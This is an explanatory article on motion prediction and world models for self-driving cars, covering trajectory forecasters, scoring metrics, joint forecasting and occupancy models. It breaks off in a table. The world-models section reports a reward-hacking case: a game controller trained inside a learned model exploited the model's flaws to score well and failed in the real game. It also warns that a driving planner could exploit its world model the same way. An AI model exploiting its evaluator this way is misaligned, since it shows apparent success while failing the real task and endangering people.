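# From trajectory forecasting to world models in self-driving cars: what makes a forecast generalisable and deployable

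## What is motion prediction, and what would make it generalisable and deployable?

Motion prediction is the task of estimating how things in a scene will move over the next few seconds from the last few seconds of sensor data. A self-driving car needs it because it shares the road with people whose intentions it cannot measure. Researchers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle, and they use "agents" for the surrounding cars, cyclists, pedestrians and other road users whose motion it must predict. Robots in factories and homes face the same problem, but *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the research concerns driving. Roads have lanes and rules, every trip has the same kind of goal, and large public datasets let research groups compare results.

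For years a forecast meant a handful of possible paths for each nearby agent. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have increasingly built driving world models, which learn to predict how a whole scene will evolve, usually given the ego vehicle's actions. Either kind of forecast has to be good enough for a car to drive on, including in places that were not in the model's training data.

### One left turn

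A self-driving car waits to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. Its light is green, but so is the light for oncoming traffic, and there is no separate phase for left turns. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. Of the 21 driving behaviours in the taxonomy *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), it places the heaviest safety demands on the car. The car has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic, avoid anyone on the crossings, stay stable through the turn, and respect the signal and other drivers' right of way.

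In the conventional design, software handles the turn in five steps, together known as the driving stack. Localisation works out where the car is on a high-definition map, which stores lane boundaries, traffic signs and road geometry in fine detail. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. In Waymo's current cars, one module breaks the scene into dozens of such objects, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Prediction uses the objects' recent tracks and the map to output possible futures. Planning compares candidate paths for the ego vehicle with those futures and picks one. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The whole sequence repeats on new sensor data many times during the turn.

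The planner's basic task is to decide whether the car can clear the junction before the oncoming vehicle arrives. One predicted arrival time is not enough, because the oncoming driver may keep going, slow down or turn off. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) stresses that the same past can lead to several futures. Drivers also speed, run red lights and turn from the wrong lane.

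Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a crash in June 2022 in which a driverless Cruise car had begun an unprotected left turn when another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other car left its lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. The police report put most of the fault on the speeding driver, and Cruise maintained that its software had chosen the lesser risk. The US road safety regulator said the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" (quoted in Euronews, 2022). The forecast was sensible given the lane markings, but the planner gave too little weight to the possibility that a driver already breaking two traffic rules would also go straight on instead of turning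 right.

With more than one oncoming car, the planner also needs forecasts that are consistent with each other. Suppose cars A and B approach nose to tail, with A in front, and each has a 50% chance of slowing to let the ego vehicle through. If B slows exactly when A does, the chance that both slow is 50%. A model that forecasts each car separately doesn't provide this joint probability. If the planner multiplies the two separate probabilities, it gets 25%, plus another 25% for a future in which A slows and B drives into the back of it. Only a joint forecast can represent how the two drivers' choices depend on each other. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, write the separate, or marginal, forecast as $p(s_1)p(s_2)\dots p(s_n)$, where $s_i$ is the future of agent $i$, and the joint forecast as $p(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$.

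The oncoming driver is also watching the ego vehicle. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes an earlier model by Rahmati and colleagues that treats the turn as a game in which one driver chooses whether to turn or wait and the other chooses whether to keep driving or decelerate. A forecast that ignores the ego vehicle's choice is therefore incomplete. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested a planner on a simulated left turn across dense traffic. The planner used forecasts that depended on its own candidate actions, and it probed whether an oncoming car would yield. Over 20 runs it had no collisions and one deadlock, while one rival planner got stuck and another waited needlessly for the oncoming car to pass. The direction of the result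 is plausible, but the sample is small, and a planner that crashed in one run out of ten on average would still complete 20 runs without a collision about 12% of the time.

### The problem in symbols

Wang and colleagues state the general problem in one line:

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

Here $t$ is the present, $o$ is the observations from the last $T_h$ seconds, and $\hat{s}$ is the future states over the next $T_f$ seconds, with the hat marking them as estimates. The model $f$ outputs $p$, a probability distribution that weights each possible future.

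The equation's definition of a state is deliberately broad. A state can be an agent's position, a grid with the probability that each cell is occupied, a cloud of lidar points or a frame of video. The equation therefore covers both a model that predicts four possible paths for an oncoming car and one that generates the next five seconds of camera footage.

To cover the left turn properly, the model must also take the ego vehicle's plan as an input and predict $p(\hat{s} \mid o, a)$, the distribution of futures given the observations $o$ and a candidate ego path $a$. Wang and colleagues call this ego-conditioned prediction. In training, $a$ is the path the ego vehicle took. In use, a sampler proposes many candidate paths and the model forecasts how the other agents would respond to each, so the amount of computation grows with the number of candidates.

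### From constant velocity to whole scenes

The earliest forecasting models used simple physics. A constant-velocity model assumes that a vehicle keeps its present speed and direction, while related models hold its acceleration or turning rate fixed. These models need little computation and work over short spans, but they don't represent a driver's reasons to brake. Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second, and its driver starts to brake gently at 3 metres per second squared. The constant-velocity forecast is wrong by 1.5 metres after one second and by 24 metres after four. By then, it places the car in the middle of the junction, when the car is slowing to a stop well short of it.

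Later methods treated agents as planners that choose the actions that best serve some goal. Neural networks then became the leading methods on public benchmarks. They learn patterns of motion from driving logs, which are recordings of real traffic made by sensor-equipped cars. Social-LSTM, an influential early network, kept a running memory for each agent and shared it between neighbours. Other networks took the map as an image or represented agents and lanes as a graph. Attention-based networks followed, and these learn how relevant agents and lanes are to one another.

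Researchers also developed models that forecast the scene itself. Occupancy models predict which parts of the road will be occupied without first identifying what will occupy them, and more recent models forecast raw lidar points or video. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes world models more broadly, as unifying perception, prediction and planning. Companies also use the term. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to the large model behind the company's cars, one part of which predicts the behaviour of other road users, produces high-definition maps and proposes paths for the car. Waymo (2026) later gave the name Waymo World Model to a generator of simulated driving.

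A driving world model usually takes the ego vehicle's actions as an input, which the basic equation for motion prediction in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* leaves out. The short summary on the survey's project page nevertheless describes motion prediction as "recently popularized under the term world models". That phrase is not in the abstract of the manuscript that Wang and colleagues marked as submitted for journal review, and the introduction mentions the world-model concept only as one of the developments that made sensor-level forecasts possible. The manuscript supports the narrower claim that world models widened what a forecast can consist of. (The survey has since been published in *Foundations and Trends in Robotics*, according to the publication list on TRAILab's *Motion Prediction* page.)

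### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, researchers replay a driving log, give the model the first part of a scene, and measure how far its forecast is from what the agents did next. The forecast cannot change the recording. In closed-loop testing, a planner uses the forecast to drive the car, on a road or in a simulator, and the other agents may respond, so each forecast affects what the car observes next.

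If the human driver in the log waited to turn left, the recording can't show whether the oncoming car would have braked for a turning one, yet a model can score perfectly by predicting that the oncoming car drives on. Open-loop scores also tend to count every metre of error alike, although an error about a car leaving the junction is harmless and the same error about a car entering it may be fatal. Some of the usual scores count only the best of several predicted paths, so a model can do well by scattering its guesses widely and leave the planner with no path that looks safe. Wang and colleagues add that a forecast that changes erratically from one moment to the next can make the car brake and swerve for no reason, which the standard open-loop scores do not measure. They cite several studies in which open-loop results were poor predictors of closed-loop driving performance.

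Closed-loop results have the opposite weakness, because they often don't show which part of the system failed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving stack, in 273 unprotected left turns. The stack collided in seven of them (2.6%) and failed the assessment. Yet on one measure of caution, 92% of the runs without a collision rated as ultra-conservative. All seven collisions happened in runs that began 0.40 to 1.11 seconds from impact. So the stack was mostly too cautious but still crashed in some runs when time was short. The collision rate alone doesn't show whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault, and finding out requires changing one module at a time.

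Among the common benchmarks, Argoverse and Waymo's motion dataset test prediction by itself, on clean input. nuPlan and CARLA test driving, and often do not measure the forecasts.

### Two standards

Wang and colleagues organise their survey around two criticisms of leading models: they fall short when deployed in real systems, and they perform worse on data unlike their training data.

On this account, a deployable model meets four requirements. It exchanges information with neighbouring modules in a suitable form, because a perception module that drops every doubtful detection may discard the cyclist most relevant to planning. It handles uncertainty from sensor to planner, whereas most benchmarks assume perfect tracks. Its developers train it jointly with the modules before and after it, so that driving errors can be used to correct its forecasts, and they evaluate it within the full closed-loop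 system.

Unlike the others, joint training is a way of building a forecaster, not evidence that the forecaster works. Wang and colleagues themselves explain that some groups keep perception separate because vision models can learn from far more data than motion models can, and because engineers find a divided system easier to inspect. Waymo describes a compromise, in which training signals pass through the whole model but the model still outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer on the car checks each proposed path.

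*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes generalisable prediction as a cycle. Developers gather broad data and train models to learn patterns that carry over to new places. On the road, the car detects unfamiliar situations and falls back on something safer, while the model adapts to local conditions. Developers then add the unfamiliar cases to the training data and repeat the cycle. Data is the tightest constraint. According to the survey's project page, Argoverse has 320,000 driving sequences and Waymo's motion dataset has 480,000, while one large vision dataset has 303 million images. Waymo runs a similar cycle on data from its own driverless cars. Software flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives, and a simulator tests the fix before release. Waymo's account includes no figures on how well forecasts carry over to a new city.

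A system can be deployable without being generalisable, and vice versa. After the June 2022 crash, Cruise switched off unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrank the area where its cars drove, which made deployment safer by reducing how much the system had to generalise. A model that generalises well may be too slow to run in a car. Waymo says its largest models are too big to run on its vehicles, and it trains smaller ones to imitate them.

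The survey sets no pass marks. Turned into questions that evidence can answer, its two standards come to roughly this:

1. With the rest of the car unchanged, does the forecast lead to fewer collisions, or less needless waiting, in closed-loop driving?
2. Does it hold up on the imperfect output of real perception, and arrive in time on the car's own computer?
3. Do the futures of different agents fit together, and do they change correctly when the ego vehicle's plan changes?
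4. Do events with a forecast probability of 10% happen about one time in ten, dangerous events included?
5. How much worse does the forecast get in cities, weather and driving customs that the training data lacked?
6. Does the car detect when a scene is unfamiliar and fall back safely, and can the model adapt without losing what it could do before?
7. Does the evidence contain enough dangerous events to support a claim of safety? Cruise counted one crash of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns.

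## How does a trajectory forecaster predict each road user, and how is it scored?

Trajectory forecasters predict a few possible paths for each road user. Most of the leading ones are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) describes one from Waymo that is simple enough to follow from input to output.

### From tracks and map lines to six paths

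To predict the oncoming car in the unprotected left turn, the model first shifts and rotates the scene so that the car sits at the origin and faces a fixed direction. A right turn then looks much the same wherever it happens.

The model receives the position, velocity, acceleration and size of the car and up to 64 of its nearest neighbours, at up to 11 moments in the last second. It also receives up to 32 traffic signals and a map made of up to 512 pieces of polyline, short straight segments that trace lanes and road edges, each labelled by type. These inputs have different numbers of features, so the model multiplies each by a learned matrix to get vectors of the same length.

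Attention then relates the vectors to each other. The model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each vector, and replaces the vector with a weighted sum of all the values:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when item $j$ matters to item $i$. For the oncoming car, the weights might be large for the lane ahead of it and for a pedestrian near the crossing. After several rounds of attention, each vector contains information about the rest of the scene.

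Attention compares every vector with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of vectors. The limits above allow about 1,600 vectors, which makes about 2.5 million pairs to compare per round. One version that Nayakanti and colleagues entered on Waymo's benchmark first condenses the scene into 192 vectors. In their tests, this kind of condensing made models 2 to 16 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy.

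A second network, the decoder, starts from a set of learned query vectors, one for each candidate path. Each query attends to the encoded scene, and the decoder converts the result into a probability for the path and four numbers for each future time step: a mean position $(\mu_x, \mu_y)$ and a spread $(\sigma_x, \sigma_y)$. A candidate path, or mode, is therefore a series of mean positions with a spread around each one. MTR, another widely used transformer, builds its queries from typical endpoints, as *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) explains, so each query begins with a rough destination. Wayformer's benchmark version runs three decoders with 64 paths each, then merges the 192 candidates into six by grouping paths that end close together.

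Training has to cope with the fact that only one future happened. If every path had to match the recording, the paths would all drift towards a compromise, and the compromise between turning right and driving straight on runs over the kerb. Wayformer therefore finds the path whose mean lies closest to what the car did, numbers it $\hat\imath$, and trains on that path alone. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

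$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\hat\imath} + \sum_{t}\left[\log\sigma_x^t + \log\sigma_y^t + \frac{(x^t-\mu_x^t)^2}{2(\sigma_x^t)^2} + \frac{(y^t-\mu_y^t)^2}{2(\sigma_y^t)^2}\right]$$

where $(x^t, y^t)$ is the true position and every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ belongs to path $\hat\imath$. The first term raises the probability of the closest path. The sum, known as the regression term, pulls that path towards the truth and leaves the others where they are, so over many scenes different queries come to specialise in different manoeuvres. The method is still current: Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, also train only the closest path's positions, although their model builds each path piece by piece.

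### Four scores and a worked example

Let $y_t$ be the agent's true position at step $t$ of $T$, and let $\hat y_t^k$ be its position on predicted path $k$ of $K$, which has probability $p_k$. The usual scores for one agent are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat y_t^k - y_t \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat y_T^k - y_T \rVert$$

$$\text{miss} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if minFDE} > 2\text{ m}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier-minFDE} = \text{minFDE} + (1-p_{k^*})^2$$

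where $k^*$ is the path with the smallest final error. The miss rate is the share of cases that are misses. The two-metre limit is Argoverse's. Waymo sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and the rules on Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page widen them with time and speed. After eight seconds a fast car may be 6 metres out lengthwise and 3 metres sideways, and an agent that started below 1.4 metres per second gets half of that.

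In an invented example, the forecast for the oncoming car has three paths instead of six. The car drives straight on and is 10, 20 and 30 metres along the road after one, two and three seconds.

| Predicted path | Probability | Predicted positions (m along, m to the side) | Errors (m) | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight on | 0.05 | (10, 0), (19, 0), (28.5, 0) | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
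| Brakes for the ego vehicle | 0.60 | (8, 0), (12, 0), (14, 0) | 2, 8, 16 | 8.67 | 16 |
| Turns right | 0.35 | (9, 0), (16, 3), (18, 9) | 1, 5, 15 | 7.00 | 15 |

The minADE is 0.83 metres, the minFDE is 1.5 metres, and the case does not count as a miss. These are good scores, yet the forecast gave a 95% probability to the car braking or turning off, and a planner relying on it might have turned across the car's path. A second forecaster that predicted the same three paths but gave 90% to driving straight would get the same minADE, minFDE and miss rate.

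Only Brier-minFDE separates the two forecasters, with 2.40 for the first and 1.51 for the second. Its probability penalty can never exceed 1, so giving no probability to what happened adds only as much to the score as a path that ends one metre further off. The penalty also slightly favours overconfidence. If three paths have true chances of 50%, 25% and 25% of being the best, forecasting those probabilities gives an average penalty of 0.406, while forecasting 60%, 20% and 20% gives 0.400.

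A recording shows only one outcome, so a single-path score would penalise a forecaster for also listing a right turn that was possible but not taken. Best-of-six scoring avoids this, but it rewards covering more outcomes whether or not the extra paths were likely. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that one model's minADE kept improving as it was allowed more predictions per agent.

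They also proposed mean average precision (mAP). The scorer sorts predictions by confidence, counts at most one match per agent as correct, and averages over eight types of movement so that driving straight doesn't dominate the result. The same model's mAP stopped improving after three predicted paths for short forecasts and six for eight-second ones. Waymo now ranks entries by soft mAP, which ignores extra matches for the same agent instead of counting them as errors.

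mAP measures something weaker than how well calibrated a forecaster's confidences are, although Ettinger and colleagues present it as a measure of calibration. Waymo explains that mAP uses the confidences only to rank predictions, and that they need not add up to one. Squaring every confidence would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.3 into 0.09 without changing the score. A forecaster can therefore get the highest mAP even if events it rates at 10% happen far more or less often than that.

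### The datasets and the scores of 2026

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds from six US cities, 574 hours in all. Forecasters receive one second of a scene and predict the next eight for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Published counts of its scenes vary widely, partly because researchers cut the segments into shorter examples. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds, also from six US cities, with five seconds to observe and six to predict. It scores forecasts for five kinds of moving agent, including buses and motorcyclists. Both teams searched much larger collections of driving for difficult moments, so errors on these benchmarks are larger than errors in ordinary traffic. On an early version of Argoverse 2, forecasts that assumed vehicles would keep a constant velocity ended an average of 17.4 metres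 from their true positions.

The table below lists the winner of the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge, from Wilson and colleagues, and some of the best single models from an October 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues, which excludes ensembles (several models working together). Xu and colleagues place their own model at about the level of DeMo and DONUT. The last column subtracts minFDE from Brier-minFDE to isolate the penalty for the probabilities.

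| Model | Final error of a single path (m) | minFDE, best of six (m) | Miss rate | Brier-minFDE | Probability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANet (2022 winner) | 4.61 | 1.36 | 0.19 | 1.92 | 0.56 |
| MTR | 4.39 | 1.44 | 0.15 | 1.98 | 0.54 |
| QCNet | 4.30 | 1.29 | 0.16 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
| DeMo | 3.74 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 1.84 | 0.67 |
| DONUT | 4.06 | 1.16 | 0.14 | 1.79 | 0.63 |

DONUT's best-of-six error is about 15% lower than BANet's. When a model may submit only one path, that path still ends about four metres from the road user's true position after six seconds, close to the length of a car. The single-path error is closer to what a planner faces, because the best of the six paths can only be identified afterwards.

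The probability penalties in the last column are even less impressive. A forecaster that gave each of its six paths the same probability would have a penalty of 0.69, and the newest models are close to that. All the gain since 2022 came from better paths, while the probability penalty grew. The penalty may be high partly because several of the six paths often describe the same manoeuvre at slightly different speeds, so even a forecaster that puts nearly all its probability on one manoeuvre has to split it between those paths. We can't tell from the score how much of the penalty this explains.

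Progress on Waymo's data also looks slow. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports a soft mAP of 0.456 and a miss rate of 12.1% on the validation set, against 0.451 and 12.5% for QCNet. An ensemble version of MTR had already reached 0.459 on the test set by 2023. Because that is a different set, MTR can't be ranked against the other two, but the figures show no large gain. Waymo did not run formal contests in 2026, though its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

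### Two cars at one junction

All of these scores measure one agent's forecast at a time, so they don't test whether different agents' futures are compatible. Suppose cars A and B reach a junction on crossing roads, and each is equally likely to go first. In practice one goes and the other waits, but multiplying two correct marginal forecasts gives a 25% chance that both go, the same error as with the two oncoming cars in the left turn. A planner that used this number would put the chance of a crash ahead of it at one in four. Better marginal forecasts can't fix this error, because both are already correct.

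A joint forecaster outputs complete futures for the group, such as "A goes, B waits", each with a single probability. To score them, Waymo changes the order of two operations. With $d_j^i$ for the average error of agent $j$ in predicted future $i$, and $M$ agents, the two versions of minADE are

$$\text{marginal: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\min_i d_j^i \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } \frac{1}{M}\min_i \sum_{j} d_j^i$$

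In the joint version, a single predicted future has to be right for both cars. Combining marginal paths afterwards works poorly. Two agents with six paths each have 36 combinations, and eight agents have about 1.7 million. Ettinger and colleagues' baseline kept the six pairs of paths whose probabilities had the highest products, but at this junction all four combinations of going and waiting have the same product.

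Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, solved the problem by borrowing from language models, which write a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their tokens are small movements. Every half second, an agent picks one of 13 steps forward or back and one of 13 to the side, which gives 169 possible tokens. A token for "no change" repeats the previous movement, so a car at steady speed is easy to describe. An eight-second future for two agents takes 32 tokens. The model's probability for a joint future is a product over time:

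$$p(A_1, \dots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

Here $S$ is the observed scene, $a_t^n$ is agent $n$'s token at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is all the agents' tokens before step $t$. The model is autoregressive, meaning that each step it predicts depends on the steps it has already predicted.

At the junction, the model picks the two cars' tokens independently within each half-second step, so both cars may start to move at once. In the next step, each choice depends on both cars' earlier movements, so B can brake because A has started. Seff and colleagues point out that a driver needs at least half a second to come off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes, so the model's delay is roughly the same as a human's. They sample up to 512 rollouts from each copy of the model and group them into six joint futures, each with a probability.

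In a version of this model where agents could not observe each other's predicted moves, predicted agents overlapped, meaning that they drove or walked through each other, in 4.0% of cases. The rate fell to 2.9% when agents could observe these moves. The joint model also beat the previous best entry on Waymo's interaction benchmark by 6% in mAP, although that entry had a slightly lower distance error. Still, in 41% of test cases, none of MotionLM's six joint futures was close enough for both agents, compared with 11% for single agents on Waymo's standard test set.

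Training a joint model brings back the problem of which path to correct. *IMR* (2026) compared two rules for choosing it. Choosing the closest path separately for each agent gave varied but less accurate paths. Choosing the best complete future for the whole group left some real manoeuvres without a matching prediction. A weighted mixture of the two rules improved the average Brier-minFDE on Argoverse 2's multi-agent benchmark by 0.06 over QCNeXt, the previous best.

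### What a list of paths captures, and what it leaves out

A list of paths is small and quick to compute. In Waymo's format, six paths of 16 points each, with their probabilities, come to 198 numbers per agent, while one high-definition colour video frame has about six million. *LAMP* (2026) reports 36 milliseconds per scenario on one workstation graphics card, compared with 34 for MTR, though a model that centres the scene on one agent must repeat much of the work for each of the others. A planner can check a candidate route against each path with simple geometry. Training data is comparatively easy to produce, because once software has tracked the agents, their later positions in the recording serve as the correct answers.

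People can also inspect the paths. Nayakanti and colleagues drew Wayformer's predictions beside those of an older Waymo model. The older model made obvious mistakes, predicting that cars would drive through parked vehicles and that pedestrians would walk off the pavement into oncoming traffic. An engineer investigating a crash can look up which paths the forecaster predicted and the probability it assigned to each. Wang and colleagues note that researchers value trajectories because they are both efficient and interpretable.

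The input is compact because it omits information. Nayakanti and colleagues list cues that their input lacks, including pedestrians' visual cues and the angle of a vehicle's front wheels. The oncoming car's wheels may turn before its path curves, but a forecaster that receives only boxes and speeds can't use the wheel angle to predict the turn.

If perception fails to detect a cyclist behind a van, the forecaster predicts no path for the cyclist. The benchmarks partly hide this weakness. Waymo's tracks come from powerful offline software that uses the whole recording, so even the past positions given to a forecaster are estimated using later frames that a car on the road would not yet have. Argoverse 2's tracks, however, contain realistic tracking errors.

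Debris and water don't fit the format either. A mattress in the lane has no useful history of motion, and a line of points is a poor description of a flood spreading across an underpass. Argoverse 2 labels some static objects, such as construction cones, but doesn't score forecasts for them. The forecaster also takes the road map as a fixed input. If workers closed a lane this morning and the map still shows it open, the forecaster may predict that other cars will drive down it. Argoverse 2 supplies a separate local map with each scenario, partly because junctions change between recordings, so tests on it probably include few outdated maps.

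The standard format also does not include the ego vehicle's plan. MotionLM partly addresses this by fixing one agent's future path and predicting how the other agent responds. Soft mAP rose from 0.395 without conditioning to 0.410 when each step of the prediction could use only the first agent's path up to that point, and to 0.427 when the model could use the whole future path from the start.

The version with the best score is dangerous for planning because it is given the ego vehicle's whole future. Suppose the ego vehicle is stopped behind another car and the planner is evaluating whether to drive forward. In recordings, a following car usually moves because the car in front has moved. The model may therefore predict that the front car will leave and rate the plan as safe, when carrying it out would cause a rear-end collision. The step-by-step version avoids this error, but it still learns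 only from recordings of what people did, and Seff and colleagues do not claim that it captures cause and effect.

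## What is a driving world model, and how does it predict a whole scene?

A standard trajectory forecaster leaves out the ego vehicle's plan and anything on the road that perception has not tracked. A driving world model can include both. In the narrow sense of the term, it is a learned transition function. Given the state of the scene and an action by the ego vehicle, it outputs a probability distribution over the next state:

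$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The action $a_t$ might be a speed and a steering curve, or the ego vehicle's next position. To look further ahead, the model draws one next state from the distribution, treats it as the current state and repeats. This produces a rollout, one imagined future, whose probability is the product of its steps:

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_H \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

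A trajectory forecaster outputs several possible futures with a probability for each. Most world models only produce samples, so a planner has to estimate an event's probability by counting the samples in which it happens. If the oncoming car slows in 12 of 20 samples, the estimate is 60%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

No sensor measures the complete state of a street. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats the state as something the model infers from its past observations and actions. A cyclist who has just passed behind a van should still be part of $s_t$, although the latest camera frame doesn't show them.

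### From a racing game to the road

Control engineers used predictive models long before neural networks were practical, and Jürgen Schmidhuber paired a controller with a learned predictor in 1990. The modern work follows *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents to play two video games.

In the first, a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 runs of random driving. One network learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers, $z_t$. A second network, which kept a running memory $h_t$, learned to predict the next $z$ from the current one, the memory and the action. A tiny controller with 867 parameters then chose the steering, throttle and brakes. It averaged 632 points with only $z_t$ as input and 906 with $h_t$ as well, where 900 counts as solving the game. The controller never ran a rollout while it drove, so the improvement came from having the predictor's memory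 as an extra input.

In the second game, the player has to dodge fireballs, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned model. With the model's randomness set very low, its monsters stopped firing, and the controller survived an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model. In the real game it survived 193, fewer than the 210 achieved by random actions. In other runs, the controller found ways of moving that made the model's fireballs disappear. More randomness made these flaws harder to exploit, and the best setting gave 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

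*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". A driving planner runs the same risk when it searches for the ego path with the best predicted outcome. The more paths it tries, the more likely it is to find one where the model wrongly predicts that the oncoming car will give way.

Researchers first applied world models to driving mostly in simulators. *Exploring the Interplay Between Video Generation and World Models in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes Think2Drive, which used a learned model of the CARLA simulator to train a planner. In 2023 the British company Wayve introduced GAIA-1, which learned from video of real roads.

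### Why the ego vehicle's action matters

Some models that researchers call world models take no action as an input. They only continue a recording, and their forecast is an average over whatever human drivers tended to do:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ is the share of drivers in the training data who took action $a$ in that situation. Suppose 90% of them waited at the left turn, and oncoming drivers slow down 5% of the time when the ego vehicle waits and 60% of the time when it starts to turn. The passive model then gives a 10.5% chance that the oncoming car slows. This is correct for a bystander, but the planner needs the separate probabilities for waiting and turning.

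*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a model that predicts how the future changes with the robot's actions. A model that only generates plausible video does not meet this definition.

Even a model with an action input can get cause and effect backwards. In one demonstration, Wayve's second video model, *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), received no starting video, only the speed profile of a car pulling away from rest. It generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. Cars in recordings do pull away when lights change, so this is a sensible way to make a training clip. But if a planner used the model, it could forecast that driving off turns the light green. Real video of a red light would give the model evidence against that, but GAIA-2 still receives the ego vehicle's actions for the whole clip at once.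 MotionLM had the same weakness when it received another agent's entire future path.

### Models of agents' movements

The family of world models closest to trajectory forecasting simulates traffic with motion tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, start from the usual inputs: tracked boxes for the agents and a map, which they cut into pieces no longer than five metres. Unlike MotionLM's grid of steps, SMART's tokens are half-second movements taken from real driving, so a single token can describe part of a curve, including the change of heading. For each agent, the network attends to the agent's own past, the nearby road and the other agents within 50 metres, then gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The main training loss is the cross-entropy,

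$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p(m^i_{t+1} \mid m_{\le t}, \text{map}),$$

where $m^i_{t+1}$ is the token that agent $i$ used next in the recording.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes such a model as $\pi(S_t \mid S_{<t}, C)$, where $S_t$ is the state of every agent and $C$ is the map. The formula has no separate action term, but the ego vehicle can be one of the agents. A simulator can then replace the ego vehicle's token with the planner's choice, and the other agents' next tokens will depend on that choice.

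Such a model has a different task from a forecaster. In Waymo's Sim Agents challenge, it must move every agent through a scene, and it is scored on how closely the agents' speeds, spacing and use of the road resemble real traffic. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on the 2023 version, the joint forecaster QCNeXt had the lowest distance error, with a minADE of 1.08 metres, but also the lowest realism score, 0.45 against 0.66 for SMART. A model can therefore closely match a recording and still produce unrealistic traffic when it has to generate every step.

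SMART takes less than 10 milliseconds per step on average. Its typical failure is drift, in which small errors add up until cars leave the road or hit each other. It also misses the same things as the trajectory forecaster.

### Forecasting occupied space and laser points

Occupancy models divide the space around the car into small cubes and predict what will fill each one. *OccWorld* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes two seconds of these grids as input, with each cube either empty or labelled as something such as "car" or "road". One network compresses the 200-by-200 ground plan into 50 by 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. A transformer then predicts the next set of tokens and the ego vehicle's next position, and a decoder turns the tokens back into cubes. The loss combines cross-entropy on the tokens with the squared error of the ego position.

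The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each type of object, it divides the number of cubes labelled as that type in both the forecast and the truth by the number labelled as that type in at least one of them, then averages the results over all types.

| Forecast | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OccWorld, given the true past grids | 25.8% | 15.1% | 10.5% |
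| Copy of the present grid | 14.9% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| OccWorld, from cameras, with densely labelled training data | 11.6% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| OccWorld, from cameras, with no occupancy labels | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

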